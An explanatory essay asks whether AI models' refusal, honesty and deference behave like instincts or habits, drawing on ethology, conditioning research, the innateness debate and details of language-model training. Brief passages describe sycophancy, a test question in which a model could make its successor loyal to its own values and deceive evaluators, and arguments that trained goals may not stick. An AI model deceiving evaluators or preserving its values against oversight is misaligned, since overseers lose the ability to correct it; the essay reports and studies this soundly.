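# Do refusal, honesty and deference in AI models behave like instincts or like learned habits?

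## What are instincts and habits, and how does a language model acquire its behaviour?

A large language model is a program that predicts text one fragment at a time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train these programs further to work as assistants. Much of an assistant's safety depends on three dispositions, which are stable tendencies to act in a certain way in a certain kind of situation. Refusal means declining to help with a request the model classifies as harmful. Honesty means saying what the model's own information supports, including when that information is insufficient to give an answer. Deference means accepting correction, limits and shutdown from people with the authority to oversee the model.

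It is unclear how stable these tendencies are. An assistant may refuse a request for a nerve agent in every test its maker runs, but those refusals alone are weak evidence that it will still refuse after a customer has trained it on insurance paperwork for an afternoon.

Researchers spent much of the twentieth century trying to tell instinct from learning in animals. A goose rolls an egg back to its nest by instinct, while a rat learns to press a lever. Both behaviours are reliable, but knowing how each arose helps to predict what will disrupt it. Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen, who founded ethology (the Darwinian study of animal behaviour) in the decades around the Second World War, proposed ways of distinguishing the two. Nothing in a language model is literally innate, so the comparison with animals is useful only where it yields a measurable prediction. Some of the ethologists' tests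 do yield one, because they involve removing something and observing what remains.

### How ethologists recognised an instinct

"Instinct" was a loosely defined word before Lorenz and Tinbergen. The University of Basel's teaching text *Hardwired Programs* gives William James's broad definition from 1887, the ability to act so as to produce certain ends without foreseeing them and without earlier education. Psychologists of the following decades drew up lists of human instincts, some with two entries and others with as many as 110, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics* (2009).

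In their early work, the two ethologists used a stricter definition. They counted a behaviour as innate if it was constant in form, was typical of the species, could develop in an animal that grew up apart from its own kind, and could appear fully formed in an animal that had never had the chance to practise it.

Their best-known example is the greylag goose retrieving an egg from just outside her nest. She stretches out her neck and approaches in a low waddle that, according to Psych Web's *The Contributions of Konrad Lorenz*, geese use in no other situation. She then puts the underside of her beak over the egg and draws it towards the nest, moving her beak from side to side because an egg does not roll straight. If somebody takes the egg away halfway through, she carries on, and *Simplification, Innateness, and the Absorption of Meaning from Context* describes her rolling "the remaining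 nothingness" back to the nest and tucking it under her.

Ethologists called such a sequence a fixed action pattern, meaning a stereotyped behaviour, typical of the species, that runs to completion once triggered. The trigger can be very crude. Lorenz placed a model egg the size of a football by a bird's nest, and the bird struggled with it while neglecting its own egg. In *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study*, Tinbergen (1948) argued that innate behaviour in general responds to only a few features of a situation. A male stickleback, a small fish, will attack a rough dummy with a red belly much more fiercely than a lifelike one without the red.

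The goose's behaviour clearly shows two of the marks, constant form and species typicality. The other two concern how the behaviour developed, which nobody can determine by watching an adult goose.

### The deprivation experiment

To test whether a behaviour was instinctive or learned, ethologists raised an animal without the experience it would need to learn the behaviour, later gave it the right stimulus, and watched whether the behaviour appeared. With songbirds, they reared a bird from the egg out of earshot of its own species and listened to what it sang the next spring.

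Touchton, Seddon and Tobias (2014), in *Captive Rearing Experiments Confirm Song Development without Learning*, tested whether the spotted antbird of Central America has to learn its song. They took 32 eggs from nests in Panama, hatched nearly all of them in an incubator and fed the chicks by hand. Most of the chicks died, many from an infection, and five reached maturity in soundproofed chambers. Two of the five heard no song at all. The other three heard an hour of recordings each morning of a related Amazonian species, whose song they would have learned if antbirds learn by imitation. All five sang their own species' song, and the researchers could not tell it from the songs of wild birds. Five is a small sample, but it is hard to see how the birds could have learned a song they had never heard.

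Even this clean result does not meet every criterion for an instinct, because the song did not appear fully formed. The young antbirds babbled and sang rough versions for weeks, and none reached the adult song in under 79 days. They could also hear themselves throughout. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the psychologist Daniel Lehrman objected in 1953 that a deprivation experiment shows only that the behaviour can develop without the particular experiences the experimenter removed.

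By contrast, the regent honeyeater, an Australian songbird with fewer than 250 individuals left in the wild, learns its song from adults. Zoos founded their captive population in 1995 from nestlings and housed the young males together, away from any wild adult. The males grew up singing an abnormal song that resembles the warbling of juveniles. In *Rescue of the traditional song culture of a critically endangered songbird*, Appleby, Langmore and colleagues (2026) spent three breeding seasons trying to teach captive males the wild song. Recordings alone did not work, nor did housing one adult with 13 juveniles. Live tutoring in groups of four or five did work, and by the end 32 males, 42% of those in the zoo population, sang a song statistically indistinguishable from the wild one.

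Some years ago, most wild male honeyeaters in the Blue Mountains sang much the same learned song. A visitor could reasonably have called it an instinct, because it was constant in form and typical of the species. Similarly, if every copy of an assistant refuses in the same polite words, we can infer little from that about how refusal got there or what would remove it.

Two behaviours in the same animal can also depend differently on experience. Tinbergen reports that A. Seitz raised a male cichlid fish in isolation. It fought in response to exactly the same signals as normal males, but it would also court a silvery ball, whereas normal males never courted any dummy, however accurate. So its trigger for fighting had developed normally without company, but it needed experience to make its trigger for courtship more selective. Refusal, honesty and deference could differ in this way within a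 single language model, which is a reason to test each one separately instead of asking whether the model is "aligned".

### Habit, conditioning and extinction

In *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, Bouton (2021) defines habits as extensively practised behaviours that an animal performs automatically in response to cues, without the goal in mind.

Conditioning is the learning of such links, and psychologists distinguish two main kinds. In Pavlovian conditioning, an animal learns that one event predicts another. In *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues (2026) played mice two tones and followed each with sugar water half the time. The mice began to lick when they heard a tone, before any sugar water arrived. In instrumental conditioning, the animal's own action brings the reward, as when a rat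 presses a lever and gets a food pellet.

Experimenters can test whether a rat that has learned to press a lever for food pellets is now pressing out of habit. They feed the rat a pellet away from the lever, then give it an injection that makes it ill, so that it comes to dislike the pellets. They then give the lever back, but pressing it no longer delivers food. If the rat presses less than before, it was pressing to get the pellets, and if it presses just as much, it was pressing out of habit.

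Extensive practice doesn't always produce a habit. Bouton and colleagues trained rats to press a lever during a 30-second tone, and after 66 sessions and about a thousand rewards the rats were still pressing to get the pellet rather than out of habit. A habit formed when every tone brought a reward, but not when only half did. Bouton's explanation is that a rat stops paying attention to what it is doing once the result is fully predictable. Habits also depend on surroundings. A rat that presses out of habit in one box presses less in a different one.

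Extinction is the fading of a conditioned response when the reward stops coming. When Jeong and colleagues played the tones to their mice without sugar, the licking faded, but under the standard procedure it returned within a few trials once they gave the mice sugar again.

If a language model's refusal works like a habit, it should depend on cues that were present in training, perhaps the wording of the request or the chat format, and weaken when those cues change, even if the request is just as harmful. If something deeper supports refusal, wording and format should matter much less.

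### From random numbers to an assistant

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turn text into a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The weights start out random, so the output is random too. Developers then adjust the weights in stages, and everything the model does later comes from those adjustments.

Pretraining is the first and longest stage. The model receives a stretch of text, assigns probabilities to the next token, and incurs a penalty that depends on the probability it gave to the token that really came next:

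$$\text{penalty} = -\log p(\text{next token} \mid \text{text so far})$$

The penalty is about 0.7 if the model gave the right token a probability of one half, and about 4.6 if it gave it one in a hundred. The training program then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have lowered the penalty, and repeats this across trillions of tokens. The K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence described one such process from end to end in *K2-Horizon* (2026). Its largest model, with 375 billion weights, was trained at this stage on 15.1 trillion tokens from web pages, code, mathematics, scientific literature and text in many languages. Other models wrote much of this material.

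The result is a base model, which continues text but isn't specifically trained to answer questions. Given a question, it might produce an answer or four more questions, as on an exam sheet.

Midtraining comes next, with the same prediction task on less text of higher quality. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training, usually smaller than pretraining and larger than post-training, with more code, mathematics and instructions in the data. The K2 team used 1.9 trillion tokens in this phase, including records of AI agents at work in the same chat format that the finished assistant would use. The model therefore picks up assistant-like behaviour before the stage that supposedly creates the assistant, which makes it harder to say what the model was like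 before it was trained as an assistant.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, and it mixes three techniques.

With supervised examples, the model trains on conversations in which a person or, often, another model has written good replies. It still learns to predict the next token, but training typically scores only its predictions of the assistant's words. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published recipe for this stage, used 9 million examples totalling 44.5 billion tokens.

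Preference training uses pairs of replies to the same request, one better and one worse. Direct preference optimisation, a common version, raises the probability of the better reply relative to the worse one and uses a frozen copy of the model as a reference to limit how far the model changes.

In reinforcement learning, the model tries a task without example answers to copy, something scores the attempt, and the training program makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score can come from a simulated customer or from a check on a mathematical result. Where no firm check exists, as with the tone of an open-ended reply, developers often use a score as a substitute for human judgement.

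The order of training stages varies between developers. *Rufus-Air* describes starting with supervised examples, followed by several rounds of reinforcement learning and finally human feedback. The K2 team trained five separate specialists by reinforcement learning, merged their weights into one model and finished with supervised examples. A disposition that one lab teaches last may therefore come earlier at another and be followed by a lot of other training.

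The stages differ greatly in size. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) collects the token counts for two open models, Olmo 3 and SmolLM3. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues built a smaller research model from scratch, with 6.9 billion weights. The shares in the last column were calculated by division.

| Model | Pretraining tokens | Midtraining tokens | Post-training tokens | Post-training share |
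|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | 5.93 trillion | 150 billion | 45 billion | 0.7% |
| SmolLM3 | 8 trillion | 3.2 trillion | 37.5 billion | 0.3% |
| *K2-Horizon*, 375B | 15.1 trillion | 1.9 trillion | 330 billion (supervised examples only) | 1.9% |
| Tice and colleagues | 500 billion | 50 billion | about 4 billion (supervised examples only) | 0.7% |

Post-training is a small part of training, and only some of it concerns safety. Tice and colleagues used 2.15 million conversations as supervised examples, of which 150,000 concerned safety, and 270,000 preference pairs, of which 26,000 did. These small shares explain why people suspect that refusal is superficial, but they aren't enough to show that it is. Post-training comes late and aims directly at behaviour, so a small amount of well-aimed training might affect behaviour more than a much larger number of web pages.

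Training can continue after the developer releases a model. A customer can fine-tune the model, which means training it briefly on their own data, sometimes only a few hundred examples. An insurer, for example, might fine-tune a model to write claims letters in its house style. Researchers call this benign fine-tuning when the data contains nothing harmful. Some developers offer fine-tuning as a service and can inspect the data customers upload. If the model's weights are public, anyone with suitable hardware can fine-tune it unobserved.

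### Refusal, honesty and deference in practice

In one example of refusal, a user asks for a text message that impersonates a bank to get the recipient to type in a password. The assistant declines to write it but offers to explain how people can spot such messages. The definition of refusal depends on what the model judges harmful, so the model can err by missing harm or by seeing it in an innocent question, such as how to kill a stalled computer process.

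A model is honest when it says what its information supports. Suppose a user asks in which year a small-town library opened, and nothing in the model's training settles it. The honest reply is that the model does not know, although it could just as easily produce a plausible year such as 1911. An honest model can still be inaccurate, because it may repeat a mistake from its training data. Under social pressure, the usual failure of honesty is sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. For example, a model correctly answers that 17 times 23 is 391, then apologises and agrees when the user insists that it is 401.

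Deference can look like caving in when a user disputes a correct answer, but the two are different. Suppose an AI agent is halfway through reorganising a company's files when the engineer in charge tells it to stop. A deferential agent stops without finishing the job, though it may point out that half the files are now in the wrong place. It can accept the instruction and still disagree about the facts. A model that gives up its correct answer to 17 times 23 because a user objects has not shown any respect for oversight.

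Researchers also test deference with harder cases. In one of the 4,174 questions that Tice and colleagues used to measure misaligned behaviour, the model must design its own successor. It can make the successor follow the developers' specification, in which case the model's own preferences may disappear, or it can make the successor loyal to the model's values and deceive the evaluators about this.

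The depth of these dispositions matters because developers train models more than once and people use them for tasks outside that training. Otherwise, a shallow habit would work just as well. Developers keep training models to add skills, and each round changes the same weights that refusal depends on. Customers also adapt models for their own purposes. The K2 team has published the final weights of all six of its models along with intermediate checkpoints from every stage, 380 in all. This helps researchers, but it also means that any safety training in the models has to withstand changes made by anyone who downloads them.

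Models also face situations that their training didn't cover. Tice and colleagues note that their own post-training safety data dealt largely with misuse, such as requests for dangerous capabilities or toxic text, while their test questions dealt with deception and the pursuit of power. A model can train on 150,000 conversations about misuse and still have almost no practice at deciding whether to deceive the people evaluating its successor.

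## Why did developmental biologists reject the split between innate and learned?

In "A critique of Konrad Lorenz's theory of instinctive behavior", Daniel Lehrman objected to the deprivation experiment on logical grounds. A songbird hatched in a soundproofed chamber still has light, warmth, food, gravity, its own body and its own voice. Calling its song innate makes a claim about the influence of everything left in the chamber, which the experiment didn't test.

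Lehrman gave evidence that experimenters often can't tell beforehand which experiences might matter to a behaviour. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he collected studies of behaviour that was typical of its species and appeared in isolated animals, but still depended on feedback from the environment. This weakens the objection an ethologist might raise, that some experiences are too obviously irrelevant to need testing, such as the effect of gravity on how birds learn to sing.

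### Before the egg hatches

Some of those studies were by Zing-Yang Kuo, a Chinese psychologist trained at Berkeley who had been attacking the idea of instinct since 1921. Kuo called instinct theory "finished psychology", because a psychologist who labels a behaviour instinctive tends to stop looking for its causes. He argued that to show a behaviour was hereditary, a researcher would have to identify a fixed pattern of behaviour, the nerves and muscles that produce it, and a link from those nerves and muscles to particular germ cells. He thought nobody had done even the first of these.

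A chick pecks almost as soon as it hatches, with no visible chance to practise. Kuo cut windows in eggshells and watched the embryos. Early in incubation, the beating heart rocks the embryo's head up and down. Later the embryo bends its head actively and its bill opens as the head moves. Later still, it swallows the fluid that gets in. Lehrman argued from this that the hatchling's peck, which combines a lunge, an open bill and a swallow, develops from movements that begin long before hatching. The observations are suggestive, but they don't establish that the later movements depend on the earlier ones.

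Some evidence supported the other side. In the 1920s Leonard Carmichael kept salamander embryos in a drug that stopped them from moving. When he removed the drug, they swam much like salamanders that had been moving all along. By Lehrman's own rule, this is good evidence that salamanders don't need practice to swim, but it doesn't show what else they need.

Gilbert Gottlieb's mallard experiments are more convincing than Kuo's work because Gottlieb intervened. A mallard mother calls her ducklings to follow her out of the nest. *Developmental and dynamic systems* recounts that newly hatched ducklings strongly prefer this call to those of other species, even if their eggs were incubated in isolation. An ethologist of the 1930s would have called the preference innate and not investigated further.

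Gottlieb noticed that ducklings start calling before they hatch. In a 1968 study quoted in the review *Development of the capacity to suffer in embryos and chicks*, he and his colleagues recorded at least three kinds of call from duck and chick embryos, and almost all the duck embryos could produce multiple notes by day 24. So a duckling in an isolated egg still hears its own calls. Gottlieb muted embryos before they hatched, and the preference for the mother's call disappeared. When he muted embryos in isolated eggs and played them a chicken's call, they hatched preferring that call.

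Mameli and Bateson point out in *Innateness and the sciences* (2006) that the call a duckling makes in the egg differs in many ways from the adult call it later prefers, so the duckling can't simply be memorising the adult call. They also describe the effect more cautiously, as an improvement in the duckling's ability to recognise the adult call. On either description, isolating the egg had failed to remove an experience that mattered, and it's hard to see how it could have, since the duckling was hearing its own voice.

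Laughing gull chicks peck at a parent's bill from the start and get half-digested food from it. They rarely peck when no parent is there. In *Pecking of Laughing Gull Chicks at Models of the Parental Head*, Jack Hailman tested which features of the parent's head set off the pecking by counting chicks' pecks at coloured cardboard models, a method he took from Tinbergen and Perdeck's earlier work on herring gulls. Seven years later, in *How an Instinct is Learned*, Hailman (1969) concluded that this instinct isn't fully developed at birth and that the chick's experience strongly affects its normal development. A new hatchling often misses the bill, and its aim improves over its first days in the nest. Newly hatched lesser black-backed gulls, a related species, peck at a wide range of objects, and experience quickly makes them choosier.

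A day-old gull already pecks, and over the next week it learns to peck in a way that precisely fits the parent. An observer who saw the gull at only one of these ages would miss that learning, and one who saw it only at a day old would conclude that the pecking was inborn.

### What Tinbergen gave up and what Lorenz kept

Tinbergen largely accepted the criticism. By 1963 he was calling it "heuristically harmful" to describe behaviour as "innate", meaning that the word led research in the wrong direction. He also agreed with Lehrman that the result of a deprivation experiment must be stated negatively, by naming only the feature of the environment that had no influence. He and his students turned to studying how a behaviour helps an animal survive and reproduce.

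In 1965, Lorenz conceded that every trait needs an environment to develop and that no trait is innate in itself. But he kept the distinction between innate and learned by applying it to information instead of traits, arguing that some of the information that makes a trait fit its environment could be innate.

Lorenz meant information in the sense that a key's shape is informative about a lock. A woman's hands develop calluses where work rubs them, so the rubbing puts information about her work into her calluses. Ostriches, however, hatch with calluses already on the parts of their legs that will bear pressure, which rubbing can't explain. Lorenz argued that natural selection had favoured birds with calluses in the right places over many generations, and that the genome now carries the result.

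An animal can therefore come to fit its surroundings through information from its own environment or information inherited from its ancestors. The water flea *Daphnia pulex*, for example, monitors the water for chemical traces of predators as it develops, and grows armour if it detects them. Human carriers of the sickle cell gene have some resistance to malaria, and the gene survives only where that protection outweighs the harm it does to people with two copies. So carriers have, in a sense, inherited information about the malaria their ancestors lived with.

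The deprivation experiment then tests only whether an animal acts on a particular piece of information that the experimenter has withheld. Lorenz's example was a male stickleback that had never met another male, so it couldn't have learned that rivals have red bellies. If it attacks a red-bellied dummy at first sight, the information must have come from somewhere other than experience with rivals. *How not to identify innate behaviors* explains that Lorenz considered a failure to respond less informative. The fish may have needed to learn the response, but the experimenter may also have withheld "building stones", his term for materials that any normal development requires. For example, a fish raised in the dark might fail to attack because its eyes never developed properly.

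(The stickleback was an unlucky choice of example. Mameli and Bateson report that nobody has replicated Tinbergen's experiment on the fish's response to red. Lorenz's argument doesn't depend on it, but the best-known illustration of innate information is much weaker than its fame suggests.)

Lehrman replied in 1970 that experiences don't divide neatly into those that inform and those that support. Some behaviours need a very specific experience, others develop with almost any experience, and many fall in between. Gottlieb's ducklings don't fit Lorenz's scheme well. The duckling's own chirping doesn't contain the mother's call, so it isn't instruction, but it contributes far more to the duckling's preference for that call than warmth or food does.

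Philosophers have also questioned whether genes carry information about behaviour in any special sense. Peter Godfrey-Smith argued that a gene can code only for the order of amino acids in a protein, and that any later effects are consequences of the code rather than part of it. Similarly, President Nixon ordered a cover-up of the Watergate burglary, which led to impeachment proceedings against him, but he didn't order those proceedings. In a looser sense, genes do carry information about traits, as smoke carries information about fire, but so do many features of the environment. In some turtle species, eggs kept above about 30 °C become females and cooler eggs become males, so nest temperature predicts sex much as a chromosome does in mammals. Some reptile parents build nests of rotting vegetation that stay within a suitable temperature range. Natural selection has therefore shaped this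 signal too, although it lies outside the genome.

Lorenz kept a sharp division between innate and learned for the rest of his career, according to *The instinct concept of the early Konrad Lorenz*. His revised question, "Where did this fit between animal and environment come from?", is still better than his original one because it often has an answer, as it does with the ostrich, though it is hard to answer in some cases.

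### Several properties under one word

Lehrman questioned what an experiment can establish, and the biologist Patrick Bateson later questioned the word "innate" itself. In 1991 he listed six meanings that scientists attached to it, including present at birth, not learned, shared by the whole species and unchanging through development. He worried that people gather evidence for one meaning and then assume the others. For example, a researcher might observe a behaviour in newborns, call it innate, and then assume that upbringing won't alter it. Hailman's gulls show why that inference is unsafe.

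The philosopher Paul Griffiths argued in 2002 that the inference would be reasonable only if some common cause held the properties together. The nineteenth-century biologist August Weismann thought he had found one in the germ cells. He believed that natural selection could act only on traits that come directly from these cells, and that they were the only source of stability in development because the environment just disturbed it. If both were true, traits shaped by selection would also be stable. But the environment can stabilize development too. Every mallard embryo that can call will hear its own calls, so this part of its environment is about as dependable as its genes.

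Griffiths suspected that the bundle survives because it comes naturally to people, including scientists. He and his colleagues gave members of the public descriptions of birdsong that varied in whether the song was unaffected by upbringing, whether the whole species shared it, and whether it served a purpose. Each feature separately made people more willing to call the song innate, though purpose had a smaller effect. Joshua Knobe and Richard Samuels later put the same questions to scientists, who answered much as the public had. The number of scientists was fairly small, and the questions covered only birdsong.

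Mameli and Bateson went through 26 proposed definitions of innateness. Many are easy to reject. "Genetically determined" fits no trait if it means that genes alone are enough to produce it, and "genetically influenced" fits every trait. "Present at birth" excludes adult sexual behaviour and includes whatever an animal has learned in the womb or the egg. Mameli and Bateson kept eight definitions as useful properties, then judged how those eight applied to nine traits. The table gives their verdicts for four of the properties and seven of the traits.

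| Trait | Typical of the species | An evolved mechanism protects its development | An evolved mechanism keeps it in place afterwards | Natural selection spread it through genetic variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grooming in rats | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Smiling in human infants | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Reproductive behaviour of queen bees | No | To some extent | Yes | Yes |
| Fish-snatching in ospreys | Yes | To some extent | No | Yes |
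| Phenylketonuria | No | No | No | No |
| Human belief that water is a liquid | Yes | Not really | Yes | Possibly |
| Human belief that the Earth is round | No | No | No | No |

Phenylketonuria is a genetic disease that the right diet can prevent. Most people would readily call it innate, yet it scores the same on these four properties as the belief that the Earth is round. A behaviour can also be both evolved and learned. Young ospreys take a long time to learn to snatch fish from the water. But if a mutation once made some ospreys inclined to learn this, and the ones that caught fish left more offspring, then natural selection spread a learned skill through genes.

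Mameli and Bateson leave open whether the properties go together, and propose counting how many of them each of a large number of traits has, then plotting the totals. If most traits had either nearly all the properties or nearly none, the plot would have two humps, and "innate" would be a decent name for the traits with nearly all of them. If the plot were flat, the word would not be useful. Nobody had the data when they wrote, and a handful of examples chosen to make a point can't replace it. Philosophers have since disagreed about whether the properties cluster. Nicholas Shea argued in 2012 that they don't, and Muhammad Ali Khalidi argued in 2016 that within psychology they do.

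### Attempts to repair the concept

Heritability looks like an easy way to put a number on innateness. In its broad form it is the share of the variation in a trait, across a population, that genetic differences account for:

$$H^2 = \frac{V_g}{V_p}$$

Here $V_p$ is the variance of the trait in the population and $V_g$ is the part of that variance due to genetic differences. Ariew (1996), in *Innateness and Canalization*, explains why heritability doesn't measure innateness. If adopted children's IQ scores rise and fall exactly in step with those of their biological parents and not at all with those of their adoptive parents, heritability is 1. But suppose the children's average is also 20 points above their biological parents' average and equal to that of their adoptive parents. The adoptive homes have apparently made a large difference, but heritability doesn't reflect it because it measures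 only differences between the children, not what raised all their scores. Heritability can also be zero for a trait that seems innate, such as having thumbs. If the only people without thumbs are those whose mothers took a harmful drug during pregnancy, all the variation comes from the environment.

Ariew based his own account of innateness on canalization, an idea from the embryologist C. H. Waddington. Waddington pictured a developing trait as a ball rolling down a landscape of valleys. The deeper the valley, the harder the push needed to send the ball into the next one. A trait is canalized to the extent that development reaches the same result despite differences in where it starts and what happens on the way. Ariew proposed that a trait is innate to the extent that it is canalized against the environment. Ariew (1999), in *Innateness Is Canalization*, emphasises that this makes innateness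 a matter of degree, whereas Lorenz treated it as a dichotomy.

The proposal also makes sense of an experiment by Waddington. He exposed fruit fly embryos to ether vapour, and some of them developed a second thorax, the middle section of an insect's body. In each generation, he bred from the flies that responded this way. After about twenty generations, some flies grew the second thorax without any ether. On Ariew's account, selection had turned an acquired trait into an innate one, because development no longer needed the unusual environment to produce it.

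But a trait's development can be sensitive to some environmental factors and insensitive to others. Griffiths and Edouard Machery compared two North American songbirds. Male song sparrows are highly sensitive to other males' songs as they learn to sing, while male cowbirds are relatively insensitive to them, so the cowbird's song seems more innate. But courtship with females affects the cowbird's song much more than it affects most sparrows' songs, and by that measure the sparrow's song seems more innate. Mameli and Bateson make the same point with human limbs, whose development is affected by thalidomide in the womb but not, as far as anyone knows, by how much television the mother watches. Researchers can measure a trait's canalization against a particular factor. To measure its overall canalization, they would have to decide which factors count, which is difficult without relying on a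 prior hunch about which traits are innate.

Canalization also seems to count too many traits as innate. Practically everybody comes to believe that water is wet, whatever their upbringing, but they learn this through contact with water. Samuels tried to exclude such cases by looking at how a trait arises. On his view, psychological primitivism, a feature of the mind is innate if no psychological theory could explain how the person acquired it, though biology might. This excludes anything learned, because learning is a psychological process.

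The standard counterexample to primitivism is a pill that rearranges a person's brain chemistry so that they wake up knowing Latin. Psychology couldn't explain how they acquired it, but nobody would call their Latin innate. Samuels therefore added that the feature must arise in the normal course of development. Mallon and Weinberg (2006), in *Innateness as Closed Process Invariance*, reasonably find this ad hoc. Their main objection is that the view depends on a firm boundary between psychology and other sciences, when something that belongs to neurology in one decade may belong to psychology in the next. It would be odd if a child's abilities stopped being innate because that boundary had moved. Samuels's own survey with Knobe also failed to support his view. Some participants read that birds learned their songs, and others read a description of the same process in terms of neurons. The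 second group was no readier to use the word "innate", as it should have been if primitivism captured what people mean by it.

Mallon and Weinberg keep the idea that an innate trait develops across the normal range of environments, and add a condition about the process that produces it. A process is open if it would produce many different results in different environments, and closed if it can produce only one or a few. Learning is very open, since the process that leads a child to believe that water is wet could have led to countless other beliefs. The process that lays out the body is fairly closed. A bad enough environment may prevent an arm from growing, but it almost never produces a third arm. On their view, a trait is innate to the extent that it appears in all normal environments and a closed process was its immediate cause.

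This account handles the water example, and also the gut bacteria that nearly everyone picks up from food, since eating can put many different things inside a person. But it works only if there is a fact about where one process ends and another begins. Any trait comes from a closed process if the process is described narrowly enough ("the process that produced this belief and no other"), and from an open one if it is described broadly enough, for example as a person's whole development. Mallon and Weinberg reply that biologists identify real processes by independent criteria, such as physical mechanism or evolutionary function. They concede that if this practice turned out to have no scientific basis, the concept of innateness would fail too. That is a large concession for a behaviour whose mechanism nobody has yet worked out.

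In 2018, Gualtiero Piccinini and Robert Northcott proposed that a trait is innate to the degree that its causes were already inside the organism when the organism came into existence. They measure this degree using Northcott's general theory of causal explanation. Their account applies to bodies as well as minds, and it doesn't mention genes, so it avoids the problem of genetic information. They acknowledge that some organisms have no well-defined moment of origin.

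Measuring the degree of internal causation is probably the greater difficulty. Elliott Sober had argued in the 1980s that nobody can divide up the causes of one individual's trait like this. If a woman is six feet tall, it makes no sense to ask how many of those inches came from her genes. Researchers can explain a difference between individuals, but the answer depends on the comparison they choose. Suppose one variety of corn always grows five units taller than another, whichever of two fertilisers they get. The difference is genetic. But suppose a third variety matches the taller one under one fertiliser and outgrows it by five units under another. In that comparison, the fertiliser seems to matter more, so the same plants' height now looks like a product of the soil rather than their genes. Any account that assigns a degree of internal causation has to specify the comparison, and no choice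 is obviously right. The mallard is also hard to classify, because a duckling's voice comes from inside the duckling but affects it as a sound in the egg.

### Properties that can still be measured

Researchers can still do experiments despite these objections. The philosopher Elizabeth O'Neill suggested in 2014 that scientists who call a trait innate should always state the environments across which it stays the same. The word "innate" adds very little once those environments are named. Bateson advised dropping it altogether and saying what one means, even if that takes more space.

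Lorenz's question about where the information came from is still valid, and it is often best approached by supplying the wrong information instead of none. The spotted antbirds in Panama that heard a related species every morning still sang their own species' song. Gottlieb's muted ducklings heard a chicken and came to prefer chickens. Silence couldn't have revealed that contrast, because it would have shown whether a preference developed but not how readily another could replace it.

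Which experiences a behaviour needs is a separate question. Experimenters answer it by removing one experience at a time and reporting the result in Tinbergen's negative form. They can test only the experiences they think of removing. Few people would have thought to test whether male rat pups need their mothers to lick them, yet that licking is linked to how well the males can mate as adults.

Researchers measure how much a trait varies by raising animals of the same genetic type under a range of conditions and plotting the results on a graph that geneticists call a norm of reaction. A flat line means that the trait came out the same under every condition tested, but it doesn't show what would happen outside that range. Ariew also warns that researchers usually hold each condition constant for the animal's whole development, so a trait could look stable at every temperature tested and still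 be disrupted when the temperature fluctuates.

How a behaviour developed doesn't tell us how hard it will be to change, which can only be tested once the behaviour exists. Human babies reliably begin to smile in their fifth or sixth week, but social contact and culture then reshape the smile considerably. Upbringing forms food preferences, yet they are often hard to change afterwards. Many young birds have to learn to recognise their own parents, and further experience hardly alters that recognition.

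## What in a trained model could play the part of inheritance?

A mallard egg contains a genome shaped by many generations of selection, whereas a language model begins as a design and random numbers. Anything that plays the part of inheritance in a model must be in place before developers train the model as an assistant and must affect what that training can achieve. The candidates are the design, pretraining, and the text that earlier models have left on the web and in developers' datasets.

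### Architecture and starting weights

A network's architecture determines how its layers connect and how information passes through them. Baldi and Segerie, who compare the safeguards on human intelligence with those on AI, match architecture to genes. They liken a child's innate empathy to a safe architecture, the parents' example to post-training, and moral codes such as the Ten Commandments to written principles for the model. The genetic comparison is the weakest, because they have no working example of a safe architecture and call designing one with a sense of empathy and morality an open problem. They also concede that children learn skills and norms together, whereas AI developers train a base model first and then align it.

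Still, no learning system starts blank. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, treats cognition as a function of innate algorithms, innate ways of representing information, innate knowledge, and experience. He points out that the programmers of AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without human games to copy, built in the rules, a method for searching possible moves, and layers suited to recognising the same pattern anywhere on the board, although DeepMind had described the program as starting from a blank slate. They also added a procedure that exploited the Go board's symmetry, but dropped it for chess because a chess position isn't symmetrical under rotation.

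By the same accounting, an untrained language model has an innate learning algorithm and format for representing text, but almost no innate knowledge. Nothing in its architecture concerns harm, truth or oversight. The same architecture can support an assistant that refuses to help make a nerve agent or one that explains how to make it.

Random starting weights carry no such content either, but starting weights set by an earlier process could carry a useful bias. McCoy and Griffiths (2023) built such a process in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*. They started with a small network and many artificial languages with simple rules, such as "one or more copies of AB". For each language, they trained a temporary copy of the network on some sentences and tested it on others. They then used the copy's errors to adjust the original network's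 starting weights so that the next copy would learn more easily.

The specially prepared network was tested on 56 languages it had never encountered. An ordinary network of the same design needed about ten times as many examples as a purpose-built statistical learner to perform equally well, while the prepared network came close to matching that learner. On 8.5 million words of parents' speech to children, the prepared network's advantage over the ordinary one nearly vanished. Its perplexity, a measure of error in predicting the next word, was 19.67, against 19.75 for the ordinary network. The advantage was larger with a much smaller network and one thirty-second of the text, at 51.2 against 57.4.

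McCoy and Griffiths call this prior-training. They say it gives a network a prior, which is a bias about what to conclude from limited evidence, whereas pretraining gives it information that helps with later tasks. They accept that pretraining also affects a network's biases as a by-product, but they found it a poor substitute for prior-training. So starting weights can carry something like an inheritance, but nobody has given ordinary language models starting weights of this kind.

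### Is training more like natural selection or selective breeding?

Prior-training resembles evolution in that each copy of the network learns a language and is then thrown away, and only the starting point improves. Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, notes the same pattern in animals, whose learning is lost when they die. Ordinary training instead accumulates learning in one set of weights. This difference is one reason to doubt that evolution is a good guide to how AI abilities will develop.

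Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superhuman AI to cause human extinction, use evolution to argue that training a model towards a goal need not give it that goal. They note that natural selection favoured reproduction alone and still produced people who use contraception. Critics answer that training is closer to selective breeding, because developers choose both the text a model sees and the behaviour they reward. Breeders had similar control over dogs, and most dogs are safe around people. But breeders have to wait for useful variation to appear, whereas gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights, can push every weight in a useful direction at each step.

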